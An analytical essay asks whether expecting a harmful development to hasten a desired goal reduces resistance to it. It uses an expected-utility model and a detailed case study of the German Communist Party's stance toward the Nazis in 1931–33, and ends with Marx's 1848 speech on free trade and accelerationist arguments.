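# Does expecting a harmful development to hasten a desired outcome reduce resistance to it?

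## What the question asks and how to reason about it

A hastening expectation is the belief that a harmful development will make a desired outcome come sooner or become more likely. The development may be a dictatorship, a coup, a weapon or a dangerous technology, and the outcome a revolution, a reform or a treaty. People can hold this belief without thinking the development itself is good. Writers have attributed this reasoning to German Communists before 1933, to physicists who worked on the atomic bomb and, more recently, to some people who worry about advanced AI. If people who hold this belief resist the danger less, they may be acting on a sound forecast, making a mistake, or using the belief to excuse inaction that has other causes.

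In October 1931 Hermann Remmele, a leader of the German Communist Party (KPD), told the German parliament that once in power, the Nazis would exhaust themselves faster than any other government, and the workers would unite and sweep them away. The exiled Russian revolutionary Leon Trotsky (1932) quoted the speech to attack it in *Stalinist Zig-zags on the Question of the “United Front”*. Hitler became chancellor fifteen months after the speech.

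Resistance before a harmful development is effort to prevent it, which in Remmele's case meant keeping the Nazis out of government. Resistance afterward is effort to fight or undo it. A group can be strong in one and weak in the other. Remmele promised a great deal of resistance after the Nazis took power, and his critics complained that this promise was replacing efforts to keep them out.

Under-resistance means resisting a harmful development less than the group's own goals, and the evidence available to it at the time, would justify. Because the test uses the group's own goals, an observer's dislike of a revolutionary party's goal is not evidence that the party under-resisted. A bad result is not proof either, since a group may reason well from poor evidence and still lose. However, a group that ignored plain warnings and escaped harm by luck did under-resist.

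### Four attitudes that look alike from outside

People can have many reasons for not opposing a development. Those who stay at home while a dictator takes power may be indifferent, frightened, exhausted, badly informed or counting on their neighbours to resist. They may also expect the dictatorship to hasten an outcome they want, but their silence alone is no evidence of that.

Tolerating is narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, a person tolerates something only if he objects to it but has stronger reasons to let it be. Someone with no objection is indifferent or approves, and someone who would stop the thing but can't is merely enduring it. The German Social Democratic Party (SPD) tolerated Heinrich Brüning's government in this sense in October 1931, the month of Remmele's speech. According to The Weimar Republic's *October 1931*, the government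 aimed to "buy" the party's toleration with provisions on unemployment benefit in an emergency decree of 6 October. The SPD could accept such a bargain without believing that Brüning would bring its goals any nearer.

On the usual analysis, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), hope combines a desire for an outcome with a belief that it is possible, however unlikely. Optimism requires the stronger belief that the outcome is more likely than not. A hastening expectation differs from both because it is a forecast that one development would make another more likely. Someone can make that forecast and dread the outcome. Remmele took his forecast from Brüning, though the two men wanted opposite things from it. On Trotsky's reading, Brüning had used it to frighten the middle class and the Social Democrats and so protect his own position.

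Hoping for an outcome is also different from hoping for the harmful development that might hasten it. A Communist could hope for the revolution without hoping for Hitler, and hoping for the revolution might make him work harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that interpreters of the Greek myth of Pandora disagree over whether the hope left in her jar rouses people to act or keeps the lazy from their work.

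Promoting a development means acting to bring it about. The doctrine of double effect helps distinguish this from tolerating it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, its defenders hold that a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where he may not cause the same harm as a means to that end. Someone who helps a coup along because he thinks it will set off a revolution uses the harm as a means. A party that declines to fight the coup because fighting would kill too many people foresees the harm but does not need it to achieve its goal. A group that holds back because it expects the coup to hasten a revolution falls between these cases, since it does not cause the harm but its plan depends on the harm occurring.

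### When it makes sense to resist less

Whether a group should resist depends on what it would lose by resisting, what resistance could achieve, and what the development would do. Expected utility theory gives a standard way to combine these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or how to choose means to given ends. Under this theory, one assigns a number to how good or bad each consequence is and a probability to each event, then chooses the act whose consequences have the highest probability-weighted average value.

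Suppose that resisting costs the group c and lowers the chance of the development by q. If the development happens it does harm H, and it changes the chance of the desired outcome by Δ (delta), which can be positive or negative. The desired outcome is worth V. A hastening expectation, in these terms, is the belief that Δ is above zero. (Where a group thinks the outcome certain in the end and expects only to get it sooner, ΔV stands for the worth of the time gained.)

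Let p be the chance of the development if the group does nothing. Doing nothing then brings an expected harm of pH and an expected gain of pΔV, on top of whatever chance the outcome had anyway. Resisting puts p − q in place of p in both terms and adds the cost c. Subtracting one result from the other makes p disappear, and the group should resist if

q(H − ΔV) > c.

Because p disappears, a development may be very likely and still be worth resisting, provided that effort can change its probability. Someone who calls a dictatorship inevitable is therefore claiming that q is zero, which is a much stronger claim than that it will probably come.

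Suppose a movement has an H of 100, a V of 400, a c of 10 and a q of 0.3. These figures are invented, and only their proportions matter. Without the development, the movement has a 15% chance of reaching its goal. With it, the chance is 35% if the movement survives and zero if it does not. With these figures, whether the movement resists the development depends on how likely it thinks it is to survive.

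| Chance that the movement survives | Chance of the outcome if the development happens | Δ | Gain from resisting, q(H − ΔV) | Resist at a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35% | 0.20 | 6.0 | No |
| about 90% | about 32% | about 0.17 | 10.0 | Break-even |
| about 71% | 25% | 0.10 | 18.0 | Yes |
| 40% | 14% | −0.01 | 31.2 | Yes |

If a movement assumes it will survive the development, Δ is 0.20. The expected benefit to its cause offsets 80 of the 100 units of harm, and resisting gains 6 units, less than it costs. If the same movement puts its chance of survival at 40%, the chance of the outcome under the development falls to 14%, slightly below where it started. Δ is then −0.01, and resisting gains 31.2 units, three times its cost. The two cases differ only in the movement's estimate of its survival. In both, it believes that the development would more than double the chance of the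 outcome if it survived.

Setting the two sides of the rule equal gives the break-even value, Δ = (H − c/q)/V, which is about 0.17 here. To justify holding back, the movement must be about 90% sure of surviving. In the 71% row, the movement is right to expect that the development will help, since it raises the chance of the outcome from 15% to 25%. But the movement should still resist, because that increase of 0.10 is below the break-even value.

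A second threshold lies at 0.25, where ΔV equals H. Above it, the development would be a net gain for the movement, so even resistance that required no sacrifice would be a mistake by the movement's own standards. Between 0.17 and 0.25, the movement would be better off without the development, but not by enough to justify the sacrifice needed to stop it. This is close to what philosophers mean by toleration.

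So a group that resists less because it expects a hastening effect may be acting rationally, and is not necessarily under-resisting. If it decides as a single body and follows the rule, it under-resists only when it misjudges Δ, H, q or c in a way that the evidence could have corrected. A group can make several of these errors at once. In *A Very Dangerous Strategic Error*, Bauer (1931), a supporter of Trotsky writing from Leipzig, set out what he took Remmele's position to imply: the party could not prevent a fascist victory, the victory would be no great misfortune, the fascists would soon fall apart, and their blows would unite the workers. The first claim sets q at zero, the second reduces H, and only the last two concern Δ. Refuting only the forecast of a quick collapse would therefore have left the claims about q and H, which also supported waiting, unanswered.

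Large groups can also do too little even when no member is mistaken. Finkel and Muller (1998) describe the problem in *Rational Choice and the Dynamics of Collective Political Action*. Each person can see that his own part will hardly change the result and that he will share in any success whether or not he helped, so he may leave the work and the danger to others. Finkel and Muller tested an answer to this puzzle on a national sample of West Germans interviewed in 1987 and again in 1989. Three attitudes in the first interview predicted who went on to protest: discontent with what the government provided, a belief that group action could succeed, and a belief that one's own participation mattered. Private rewards, such as social approval, counted for less. The two beliefs are judgements about q, which suggests that people's sense of their own power belongs in any explanation of why they did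 not resist. A study that ignored it could easily attribute their inaction to a forecast about the future instead.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four standing challenges to the theory behind the rule. The most serious one here is imprecise probabilities. Nobody in 1931 could have said whether Δ was 0.20 or −0.01, and if a movement can say only that Δ lies somewhere in that range, the rule favours resisting at some values and not resisting at others. Risk aversion usually favours resisting in cases like the example, because a group that gives extra weight to the worst result will not risk its existence for a favourable average. Some people will also deny that deaths under a dictatorship can be measured on the same scale as the value of a later revolution. If they are right, the rule cannot combine H and V.

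The break-even Δ falls as V rises. If the goal in the example is worth 4,000 instead of 400, it drops from about 0.17 to about 0.017. If the goal is infinitely valuable, any improvement in its chances, however slight, outweighs any finite harm. This makes movements that expect a final transformation of society especially vulnerable to hastening arguments. But if Δ is negative, even a small loss in the chance of so valuable a goal is a very strong reason to resist.

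### Three views, and what divides them

On the first view, people who hold the expectation put off the fight until a later date that they imagine will be more favourable, and by then they have lost the means to fight. Trotsky argued that nobody had grounds to assume that workers who passively let Hitler take power would "shake off" their passivity immediately afterwards, and he pointed to Italy, where workers had not done so. Mussolini had by then governed for nine years, so a German Communist could have weighed this evidence at the time. In terms of the rule, people who hold the expectation overestimate resistance after the development, and therefore Δ. If this view is right, they would have resisted more had someone talked them out of the forecast.

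Others answer that the expectation is sometimes right. Harmful developments do at times discredit a rival, split a ruling group or persuade people who had ignored a problem, and a group that foresees this and saves its strength has made no mistake. On this view, the critics judge by hindsight, remembering the forecasts that ended in disaster and forgetting those that came true. This defence is sound within limits. As the worked example shows, it holds only if the effect is positive and large enough to outweigh most of the harm, and if the group had reason to think so beforehand.

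The third view is that the expectation mostly excuses inaction that has other causes. A party may be too weak, too divided or too frightened to resist, and its leaders then find a theory that excuses them from resisting. Bauer wrote that the KPD's leadership was turning "its own incapability into a law of nature", and Trotsky called Remmele's confidence "cowardice turned inside out". This could happen in the example if the movement can lower the chance of the development by only 0.05. Resisting then gains 5.2 even when survival stands at 40%, which is too little to justify resisting, whatever the movement believes about the aftermath. Correcting the leaders' forecast would change what they say but not what they do. Whether they under-resisted would then depend on whether they were really as weak as they thought.

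Both of these critics of the KPD held the first and third views, which are compatible. Leaders may adopt a forecast because it excuses them, while members sincerely believe what the leaders tell them and stay at home. Bauer thought the idea had spread to many sincere members this way.

Three factual questions separate the views. The first is whether people who expect a harmful development to hasten an outcome they want resist it less than comparable people who don't. Comparable people must have similar power and stand to lose as much, since weak and strong parties will behave differently whatever they believe. If those who expect the hastening resist just as much, the first view is wrong, and there is no inaction for the third to explain.

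Whether the expectation is accurate is a separate question, and knowing whether the desired outcome followed is not enough to answer it. A revolution that follows a dictatorship might have come sooner without it. Δ compares what happens with and without the development, and only one of these can be observed, so any estimate must rely on similar cases elsewhere or on an argument about how the development worked. To support a charge that a group resisted too little, the estimate must also be based on what the group could have known.

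Whether the expectation causes the inaction is the hardest of the three questions to settle. Finkel and Muller warn that people who have already decided whether to protest may afterwards report beliefs that fit the decision, so they measured beliefs first and conduct later. They also found that taking part in protest changed several of the beliefs that lead to it. If a party leader makes a forecast in a speech after his party has stopped fighting, the speech is therefore weak evidence that the forecast led the party to stop. Better evidence would show that people held the expectation before they decided, or that people with the same power and fears acted differently because they expected different things.

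## How the expectation may have disarmed the German Communists

Remmele's party was large enough to affect events. In 1932 the KPD won the third-largest vote in Germany, after the Nazis and the SPD, although *Zum Verhältnis von Komintern, Sowjetstaat und KPD*, a historical introduction to the party's ties with Moscow, places it at the edge of the party system. The party did not want to save the Weimar Republic. According to *Die Wandlung des deutschen Kommunismus* (1969), it rejected parliamentary government, meant to take power by revolution and hoped eventually to reach a classless society. By its own standards, the fall of the republic was no loss in itself, but under Hitler the party stood to lose its own existence, along with the unions and workers' organisations it hoped to lead.

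### What Remmele said

Remmele, one of the KPD's three official leaders, backed his forecast with an economic argument in a speech to the Reichstag, the national parliament, on 14 October 1931. He said the Nazis wanted to print money and the inflation would ruin the mass of the people, so the Nazis would "shoot their bolt quicker than any other government". He expected the workers to form a "united front", in which Communists, Social Democrats and others would fight side by side. Remmele called the Communists "the victors of the coming day" and said the only open question was when they would overthrow the bourgeoisie, so in his view Hitler could affect only the timing of the revolution.

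Another deputy also predicted that day that an attack on the workers would unite them. Der Volksfreund's *Große Aussprache im Reichstag* (1931), a Social Democratic newspaper's account of the debate, reports that Baltrusch, a deputy from a small non-socialist party, warned the right that any government which tried to rule against the workers and break up collective bargaining would face all of them in a united front. Baltrusch meant this as a deterrent, but Remmele offered much the same prediction to the workers as a comfort, which Trotsky found infamous.

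The quotation is probably fair in substance, but an argument should not depend on any single word of it. The sentences about the Nazis come from Trotsky, who was a bitter opponent. But he wrote that the party had printed the speech in huge numbers with a membership form attached, so any reader could have caught him if he had invented lines. The online index to the official minutes, the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Registereintrag der stenographischen Reichstagsberichte* (2024), lists a speech by Remmele in the 54th sitting that runs over seven pages. It gives topics and page numbers but no text. The topics include the SPD's conduct towards Brüning, bank supervision, cartels and Japan's advance in Manchuria, but not the Nazis. *Der Volksfreund* reported that Remmele attacked the government and the SPD and celebrated a Communist victory that was failing to arrive, which fits the line about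 the victors of the coming day.

Later writers often credit the KPD with the slogan "After Hitler, our turn". The slogan does not appear in Remmele's speech as Trotsky quotes it, and it is not established that it came from Communist sources of the time. Remmele's own claims were nearly as strong, so critics of the party can make their case without it.

### Trotsky's reply

Trotsky cited France as well as Italy to support his doubt that passive workers would rise after a takeover. French republicans had been sure that the people would rise at once if Louis Bonaparte overthrew the republic. He overthrew it in 1851 and ruled until he lost a war in 1870. Two cases are weak evidence about dictatorships in general, but Remmele had offered no cases for the opposite view.

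On the united front, Trotsky said Remmele was admitting that the KPD could not unite the workers and was leaving the job to Hitler. If the party could not unite them while it had newspapers, meeting halls and seats in parliament, it needed some reason to think it could do so without them. *For a Workers' United Front Against Fascism* (Trotsky, 1932), which he had finished in December 1931, argued that there was no such reason. A Nazi victory would physically destroy the party, and the struggle would be much harder a year after a takeover than before it. Plans for a revolution in two, three or five years would be worthless if the Nazis took power within months. In terms of the rule set out earlier, Remmele had left out the chance that the movement would not survive.

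Trotsky drew his charge that the leaders were refusing to fight from an appeal that the KPD's central committee had published on 29 November 1931. The committee held that nobody could defeat fascism without first defeating the SPD. Trotsky replied that nobody sensible believed the KPD could defeat the SPD within a few months, and that the Nazis might take power in that time. He concluded that the party was planning for a Nazi victory, whether or not it admitted this to itself. If his premises are true, the party's position implied this, but its chairman, Ernst Thälmann, may not have believed it. Trotsky himself wrote that the leaders were assuming defeat partly without knowing it.

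He traced the idea of waiting for the enemy to Stalin. In the autumn of 1923, when Germany was close to a Communist uprising, Stalin wrote to two colleagues advising them to restrain the German party. He said it would be better to let the fascists attack first, because that would rally the whole working class around the Communists. This letter is better evidence of Communist leaders' motives than a public speech, since Stalin was giving advice before the decision. But he also warned in it that if the Communists tried to take power alone, they might be "smashed to pieces". He therefore had two reasons for waiting, the party's weakness and the hope that an attack would rally workers, and either could have been enough.

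Some of Trotsky's own forecasts were wrong. In December 1931 he thought that Hitler could reach power only through civil war, and he wanted every factory to have its own battalion and every city to have a map of the Nazi barracks. Thirteen months later, President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor of a coalition cabinet without a civil war. Trotsky had also allowed that a coalition might give the Nazis the key posts and let them carry out their coup from inside the government, which was close to what happened.

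### Kornilov, and what the KPD said against the comparison

Trotsky thought the KPD should have followed the example of the Bolsheviks, Lenin's party, in Russia. In late August 1917, by the old calendar, General Kornilov sent Cossack troops against Petrograd, the capital, to overthrow Alexander Kerensky's provisional government. The Bolsheviks had good reason not to help Kerensky, who had jailed Trotsky. Thousands of others were also in prison, and Lenin was in hiding. Yet the Bolsheviks formed joint defence bodies with the Mensheviks and the Socialist Revolutionaries, the rival socialist parties that supported Kerensky. When Trotsky was released, he went straight to the defence committee and met with Kerensky's allies.

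Lenin wrote at the time that the Bolsheviks would fight Kornilov without supporting Kerensky's government, and that they would put off overthrowing it. They overthrew it two months after Kornilov's defeat. Trotsky drew the rule "March separately, but strike together" from this episode. In Germany, the rule would have meant that the Communists made agreements with the SPD only to defend workers' buildings, printing presses and factories against Nazi attack. They would have shared no programme or banners with the SPD and would have kept criticising it.

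Trotsky (1931), in *Against National Communism!*, explained why the Bolsheviks had not let their two enemies fight each other. If Kornilov had won, he would have killed the best of the working class, and the party could not have taken power two months later. The Bolsheviks thought their revolution was close, but also that a right-wing dictatorship would put it out of reach. A party can therefore be sure of reaching its goal without drawing Remmele's conclusion.

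The KPD's newspaper, *Die Rote Fahne*, called the comparison fraudulent. According to Trotsky's *Lessons of the Russian Experience*, the newspaper answered that in 1917 the Bolsheviks already had arms, were competing for a majority in the soviets (workers' councils), and were on the eve of a revolution. It also argued that Brüning's "struggle" against Hitler was nothing like Kerensky's against Kornilov, so Trotsky was really recommending support for Brüning.

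The paper was right about the difference in strength. Trotsky himself had called the KPD extremely weak in the unions and factory committees. But a party too weak to stop a takeover alone has more need of allies, so the objection undermines the party's own policy. The comparison is weak for a different reason. When a general marches on a capital, the defenders know where and when they must fight, and they can agree to act together for a week. Hitler's advance took years and ran through elections and negotiations, so the SPD's leaders would have had to agree to an alliance for much longer. Trotsky thought the offer would help even if those leaders refused, because SPD members would see who was unwilling to fight. The KPD never seriously made such an offer, so nobody can say whether he was right.

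By 27 January 1932, Trotsky was writing that the KPD had stopped saying, about two months earlier, that Hitler must take power in order to exhaust himself. It now said that the fight could not wait until he was in office. Trotsky agreed with the new position but complained that the party had not acted on it. Brüning's decrees had gone through unopposed, and the party's scattered strikes had achieved little by its own account. He was sure that most members sincerely wanted to fight.

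This counts somewhat against the view that the forecast held the party back. Dropping it should have led the party to make somewhat more effort. Two months may have been too short for that to show, but a year later the policy was still much the same. The party launched a campaign called Antifascist Action in May 1932 and kept control of it. Kinner (2003), in *Die verkannte Niederlage der KPD und Komintern*, describes a leadership that in January 1933 still aimed its main blow at the SPD and accepted a united front only "from below", that is, with Social Democratic workers who would act without their leaders.

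### The SPD as the main enemy

The policy rested on the doctrine of social fascism, which classed social democracy as a variety of fascism. The doctrine came from the Communist International (Comintern), the Moscow-led body that directed Communist parties. A Communist text in the document collection *Der Aufstieg der NSDAP (1930/32)* argues that every party except the KPD was helping to carry out the Young Plan, the schedule for Germany's war reparations. According to the text, the authorities in Thuringia, where Hitler's "Third Reich" supposedly already existed, enforced the plan exactly as the authorities in Prussia did under the SPD. The text concludes that the Nazis' nationalist talk was as hypocritical as the SPD's talk of social justice, and that both parties were auxiliaries of the ruling class.

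A Communist who believed this had little reason to fear Hitler in particular, even without expecting any benefit from his rule, because a Nazi government much like a Social Democratic one would add almost no harm. According to Kinner, the party went further and believed that Germany had been under a fascist dictatorship since the early 1930s, before Hitler held any national office. Trotsky objected that the Social Democrats deceived the workers, while the Nazis wanted to kill them.

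In April 1931 the Comintern's executive met in Moscow, and its spokesman Dmitry Manuilsky told the delegates that the main enemy in Germany was not Hitler's fascism but the Brüning government and, above all, the SPD, which kept Brüning in office. Hoppe (2007), in *In Stalins Gefolgschaft*, a history of Moscow and the KPD, reconstructs what followed in the chapter *Der „wiederentdeckte" Hauptgegner* ("the 'rediscovered' main enemy"), using Comintern files unavailable to earlier historians. The KPD's leaders needed little persuading. They and Moscow agreed that the Nazi party was about to fall apart after a mutiny in its paramilitary wing, the SA. Manuilsky even thought this would help the Communists, because the SPD would find it harder to explain why it tolerated Brüning as Hitler's chances faded.

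So in the spring of 1931 the leaders expected the Nazis to collapse before taking power, whereas in October Remmele expected them to collapse afterwards. The earlier mistake could lead the leaders to neglect resistance even if they didn't expect Nazi rule to hasten revolution. Resistance can't lower the chance of an event by more than the chance itself, so resisting an unlikely event achieves little. In the invented example used earlier, a movement that puts the chance of the development at 5% gains at most 8 units by resisting and gives up 10 to do so, even if it is certain that the development would destroy the movement.

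The clearest test of the leaders' reasoning came that summer. Most Germans lived in Prussia, where a coalition led by the Social Democrat Otto Braun governed and controlled the police. The Stahlhelm, a right-wing veterans' league, had forced a referendum on dissolving the Prussian parliament, with the support of the Nazis and the conservative nationalists. The KPD had refused to join them. Its district secretaries had rejected the idea twice in the first half of 1931, largely because they did not want to alienate Social Democratic workers.

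On 13 July a major bank failed, and depositors all over Germany rushed to withdraw their savings. Heinz Neumann, a rival of Thälmann's in the party's inner leadership, thought capitalism was ready for the final blow. According to Remmele's later account, Thälmann answered that taking part would make a united front impossible for a long time. Two days after the bank failure, Neumann and Remmele wrote to Wilhelm Pieck, the KPD's representative in Moscow. They did not tell Thälmann, and they wrote as if they spoke for the whole leadership. They claimed that victory was arithmetically assured and that the KPD had a good chance of becoming the strongest party in Prussia. They put more weight on the prospect that new elections would sharpen the crisis and let the party smash the Prussian government and police, which they called the SPD's strongest bulwark.

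On 17 July the KPD's politburo voted against taking part. Opinion in Moscow was divided, with Manuilsky opposed, and the Comintern asked Stalin. On 20 July Pieck telephoned Berlin to say that the politburo's decision was wrong. When his colleague asked whether everyone in Moscow thought so, Pieck named Stalin and Molotov. According to Remmele, Thälmann replied that an instruction "from over there" naturally had to be carried out. The party then gave Braun's government 24 hours to lift its ban on the Communist paramilitary league. It expected the government to refuse, and the government did.

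Wilhelm Knorin, a Comintern official, admitted in March 1932 that the strategy could have temporarily given Hitler control of the Prussian government. In Hoppe's reading, everyone in the Comintern leadership except Manuilsky regarded Nazi participation in that government as a passing stage, acceptable if it helped win over right-wing voters. The party's printing plans fit this reading, with about two million leaflets prepared for SPD voters and four million for Nazi and Stahlhelm supporters, farmers, civil servants and other middle-class groups.

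This is stronger evidence for the first view than Remmele's speech. Neumann and Remmele described the expected benefit in an internal letter before the decision, and the party then acted on it. The party not only failed to resist the Nazis but campaigned on the same side as them to remove a government that stood in their way. Still, the two men hoped the fall of the SPD's stronghold, rather than a Nazi share in power, would hasten the revolution. They expected the KPD to profit from new elections and accepted the risk that the Nazis would gain a share in power.

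Earlier historians mostly attributed the decision to Soviet foreign policy, arguing that Stalin wanted to weaken the pro-Western SPD and keep Germany from settling its differences with France. Hoppe thinks this played a minor role at most. Soviet diplomats saw no need for such a step, Moscow had not been thinking about the referendum until the letter arrived, and Stalin decided before his officials had finished a report explaining what the vote was about. Hoppe suspects the decision came from reflexive hostility to the SPD, but he concedes that the sources on Stalin's motives are missing.

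On 9 August the referendum got just under 9.8 million of the about 13.2 million votes in favour that it needed. In Wedding and Friedrichshain, two Communist strongholds in Berlin, the parties backing it together drew fewer votes than the KPD alone had won in 1930. The KPD's leaders had failed to persuade large numbers of Communist voters to vote with the Nazis against the SPD.

Writing two weeks after the vote, Trotsky disagreed with Remmele about the party's chances more than about the reasoning. He granted that voting alongside the Nazis would not have mattered if the workers had been able to crush them immediately afterwards and take power, in which case the referendum would have been a "springboard". But he complained that the party had never assessed its strength, and that with the forces it had, it could only replace Braun and Brüning with Hitler. He recalled that in April 1917 the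 Bolshevik leadership had stopped its own radicals from calling for the overthrow of the government, because the party was still a minority and only the counter-revolution would have gained.

### Communists who did fight

Many Communists resisted the Nazis at great risk. Eve Rosenhaft's *Beating the Fascists?* (1983) and James Ward's *"Smash the Fascists…"* (1981) document this resistance, including the street fighting. According to the historian Coppi, the party decided in 1930 to set up armed "self-protection" units under its district leaderships to stop the Nazi advance in working-class neighbourhoods by force. In Berlin, armed men raided SA bases one after another.

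The leadership was uneasy about the armed units. Some commanders wanted pay and mounted attacks that nobody had approved. On the day of the Prussian referendum, gunmen shot dead two police officers, Paul Anlauf and Franz Lenk, in Berlin. Thälmann condemned the killings and the raids as the work of a faction inside the party, and in 1932 the party dissolved the units. His objection may have had nothing to do with a forecast about Hitler. Shooting police officers risked a ban on the party, and a party leader with rivals has reason to restrain armed men who do not answer to him.

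The fighting rules out the simplest version of the first view, in which Communists sat waiting for Hitler to do their work. A narrower version, about the leaders, could still be true. Street fighters could keep the SA out of a tavern or a courtyard, but they could do little about elections or Hindenburg's choice of chancellor. The resistance most likely to matter nationally was joint action with the SPD, and the Communist leaders ruled it out except on terms the SPD was certain to refuse.

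Moscow's orders explain part of this. Without Stalin's intervention the KPD would have stayed out of the referendum, and Thälmann's reply to the order suggests that he carried it out without believing in it. But Moscow did not invent the plan, and the decision also depended on a forecast by two German leaders. Pieck told the party's leaders in Germany that the Comintern's reasons were roughly those in the letter from Berlin.

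Communists had deeper reasons to hate the SPD than any order they were given. In January 1919, while a Social Democratic government was in office, soldiers murdered Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht, two founders of the KPD. In May 1929 the Berlin police, under a Social Democratic chief, killed about thirty people after a banned May Day demonstration. A Communist who remembered these deaths had reason enough to refuse an alliance with the SPD, with or without a theory of history. Even Trotsky promised that the SPD would answer for Luxemburg and Liebknecht once the Nazis were beaten.

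Unemployment also mattered, because people without jobs cannot strike, and the general strike had been the labour movement's best weapon since it defeated a right-wing coup in Berlin in 1920. Hoppe reports that a Comintern official named Smolyansky examined the KPD's social make-up in late July 1931 and concluded that nobody could make a revolution with the unemployed alone. Smolyansky had a motive for saying so, since he was defending the party against the charge that it had missed its chance during the bank crisis. But Trotsky, who had the opposite motive, also thought the party was weak inside the factories. If both were right, the KPD had little power to stop Hitler on its own, whatever it believed about the aftermath.

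### The party that expected nothing from Hitler

The SPD offers a rough comparison, because it hoped for no benefit from a Nazi government. In the debate in which Remmele spoke, the SPD's leader Rudolf Breitscheid explained why his party kept Brüning in office. He said it had no confidence in Brüning but had the sharpest possible distrust of what would come after him. According to Der Volksfreund's report of the speech, the party had known that this policy would demand sacrifices from the workers and might lose it supporters at its edges, and had accepted both to protect the republic from the fascists. The two parties' behavior in 1931 therefore differed in the direction the first view predicts. The SPD kept Brüning in office to keep Hitler out, while the KPD campaigned against the governments that stood between Hitler and power.

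The difference largely disappears at the decisive moments. On 20 July 1932 Franz von Papen, Brüning's successor as chancellor, removed the Prussian government by emergency decree. The SPD and the unions did not call a strike. The deposed government went to court, and the SPD told its supporters to respond by voting in the Reichstag election eleven days later. When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the SPD's leaders urged their members to stay within the constitution and wait for him to break it. The KPD called for a general strike on both dates, but few workers followed.

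The SPD had no such expectation, yet it did no more than the KPD on those two days, so the expectation is not necessary to explain the inaction. Conditions that both parties faced would be enough to explain it. Some six million people were out of work by January 1933, the army stood behind the government, and by July 1932 Braun's ministers had lost their majority and were serving only as caretakers. But neither party could hold an effective strike without the other's members, so the KPD's policy helped to determine what the SPD could do. Social Democratic workers had little reason to answer a Communist strike call, because Communists had called them social fascists for years and had tried to bring down Braun's government in the summer of 1931. If the expectation did any damage, it did so mainly in that year, when it encouraged the KPD's leaders to treat the Social Democrats as their main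 enemy.

### After January 1933

On 21 January 1933, nine days before Hitler became chancellor, the KPD's politburo discussed how to respond to a Nazi march past its headquarters the next day. According to Kinner, the party believed at the time that a revolutionary upswing was under way.

The upswing did not come. After the Reichstag building burned on 27 February, the government suspended civil liberties and the police arrested Communists by the thousand, including Thälmann on 3 March. Nearly five million people still voted for the KPD two days later, but the government prevented its deputies from taking their seats. Members went on printing leaflets and organising underground, and many were imprisoned or killed for it. Their resistance was brave, as Remmele had promised, but by the summer the united workers' movement that was supposed to carry it out no longer had legal unions, newspapers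 or meeting places.

On 1 April 1933, after the Nazi takeover, the Comintern's executive declared that the KPD's policy had been correct and that the open dictatorship was speeding Germany towards revolution by destroying the workers' faith in democracy and freeing them from the SPD's influence. This version of the forecast came too late to have caused the failure to prevent the takeover, and it spared the executive from admitting a defeat. Moscow gave persecuted German Communists only limited help. *Das geheime Winogradow-Treffen* (Bayerlein, 2017) quotes the Social Democratic journalist Victor Schiff, who complained in early 1933 that Stalin's government was showing less solidarity with its persecuted followers in Germany than American Jews were showing with German Jews.

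Nazi rule lasted twelve years, and foreign armies ended it. Communists came to govern part of Germany in 1949, in the zone the Soviet army had occupied. That outcome does little to support Remmele's forecast, which depended on a quick economic collapse and on German workers sweeping the Nazis away themselves. The three leaders most involved in the decisions of 1931 were all dead by 1949. Stalin's police shot Neumann in 1937 and Remmele in 1939, and the SS killed Thälmann at Buchenwald in 1944.

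## Why accelerationists think worsening conditions bring change nearer

Remmele's forecast failed, but the idea behind it predates his party and has outlasted it. Accelerationists want to speed up capitalism, technology or social breakdown to bring about radical change. They give two reasons for expecting a harmful process to help them. The first is that the existing order builds what the next one will need, such as factories, machines and a large working class, and the second is that suffering drives people to revolt. Many writers use both, though the same event can bring change nearer by one argument and delay it by the other. For example, a war that destroys a country's factories undoes decades of building but may still cause a revolt. A law that shortens the working day leaves the factories intact but relieves suffering, which by the second argument makes revolt less likely.

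### Marx on free trade

Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its duties on imported grain, in 1846, and its manufacturers promised workers cheaper bread. In *On the Question of Free Trade*, a speech to the Democratic Association of Brussels in January 1848, Karl Marx replied that wages would fall along with the price of bread. He spent most of the speech on the damage that competition and machinery were doing to workers. By his figures, 36 Manchester factories employed 1,088 cotton spinners in 1829 and only 448 in 1841, though the 448 tended 53,353 more spindles. He ended by supporting free trade, but only because it "hastens the social revolution".

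Few people have said as plainly as Marx that they expect a harmful development to hasten a desired outcome. He also went further than Remmele later would, because he supported the harmful development as well as predicting that good would come of it.

Both reasons appear in the speech. Marx argued that as capital grows, it gathers in fewer hands and relies more on machines. This ruins small manufacturers and people living on small investments, who then have to join the working class. Each economic crisis speeds this up. Friedrich Engels made the argument more fully in *On the Question of Free Trade*, his 1888 preface to an English edition of the speech. He wrote that industry would outgrow the institutions that contained it, until society reached a deadlock that only a revolution could break.

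The argument from suffering also concerned what workers blamed for their poverty. They could blame grain duties and customs barriers, which Marx called "curtains" that hid their true enemy. Once these were gone and the poverty remained, workers would see that capital was responsible. The Comintern made much the same claim about Hitler's dictatorship in April 1933. On this account, misery alone would not be enough, since people who blame the wrong cause may revolt against the wrong target or not at all.

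Marx had one good example of workers gaining from a policy meant to exploit them. English workers joined the manufacturers against the landlords over the Corn Laws. They knew that the manufacturers wanted lower wages, but they preferred to have only one enemy left. The angry landlords then helped the workers pass the Ten Hours Bill, a limit on factory hours that workers had demanded in vain for thirty years. This is poor evidence that misery leads to revolution, because the workers gained from a quarrel between two powerful groups, and the result was a reform that made their lives easier.

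Marx also had little to lose by supporting free trade. The Corn Laws were already gone, and he did not think tariffs protected workers. He saw them as a way to build up large-scale industry, which would then depend on the world market anyway. If workers suffer about equally under free trade and protection, H in the rule set out earlier is small, and even a slight gain for the revolution can justify choosing free trade. A German Communist could not reason this way about Hitler, because the party stood to lose far more under him than under Brüning.

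Events did not support the forecast. Revolutions broke out across much of Europe within weeks of the speech, but not in Britain, the large country that had just moved to free trade. Engels himself wrote that British trade grew enormously from repeal until 1866, and he credited much of the growth to the removal of duties, along with new goldfields, railways and steamships.

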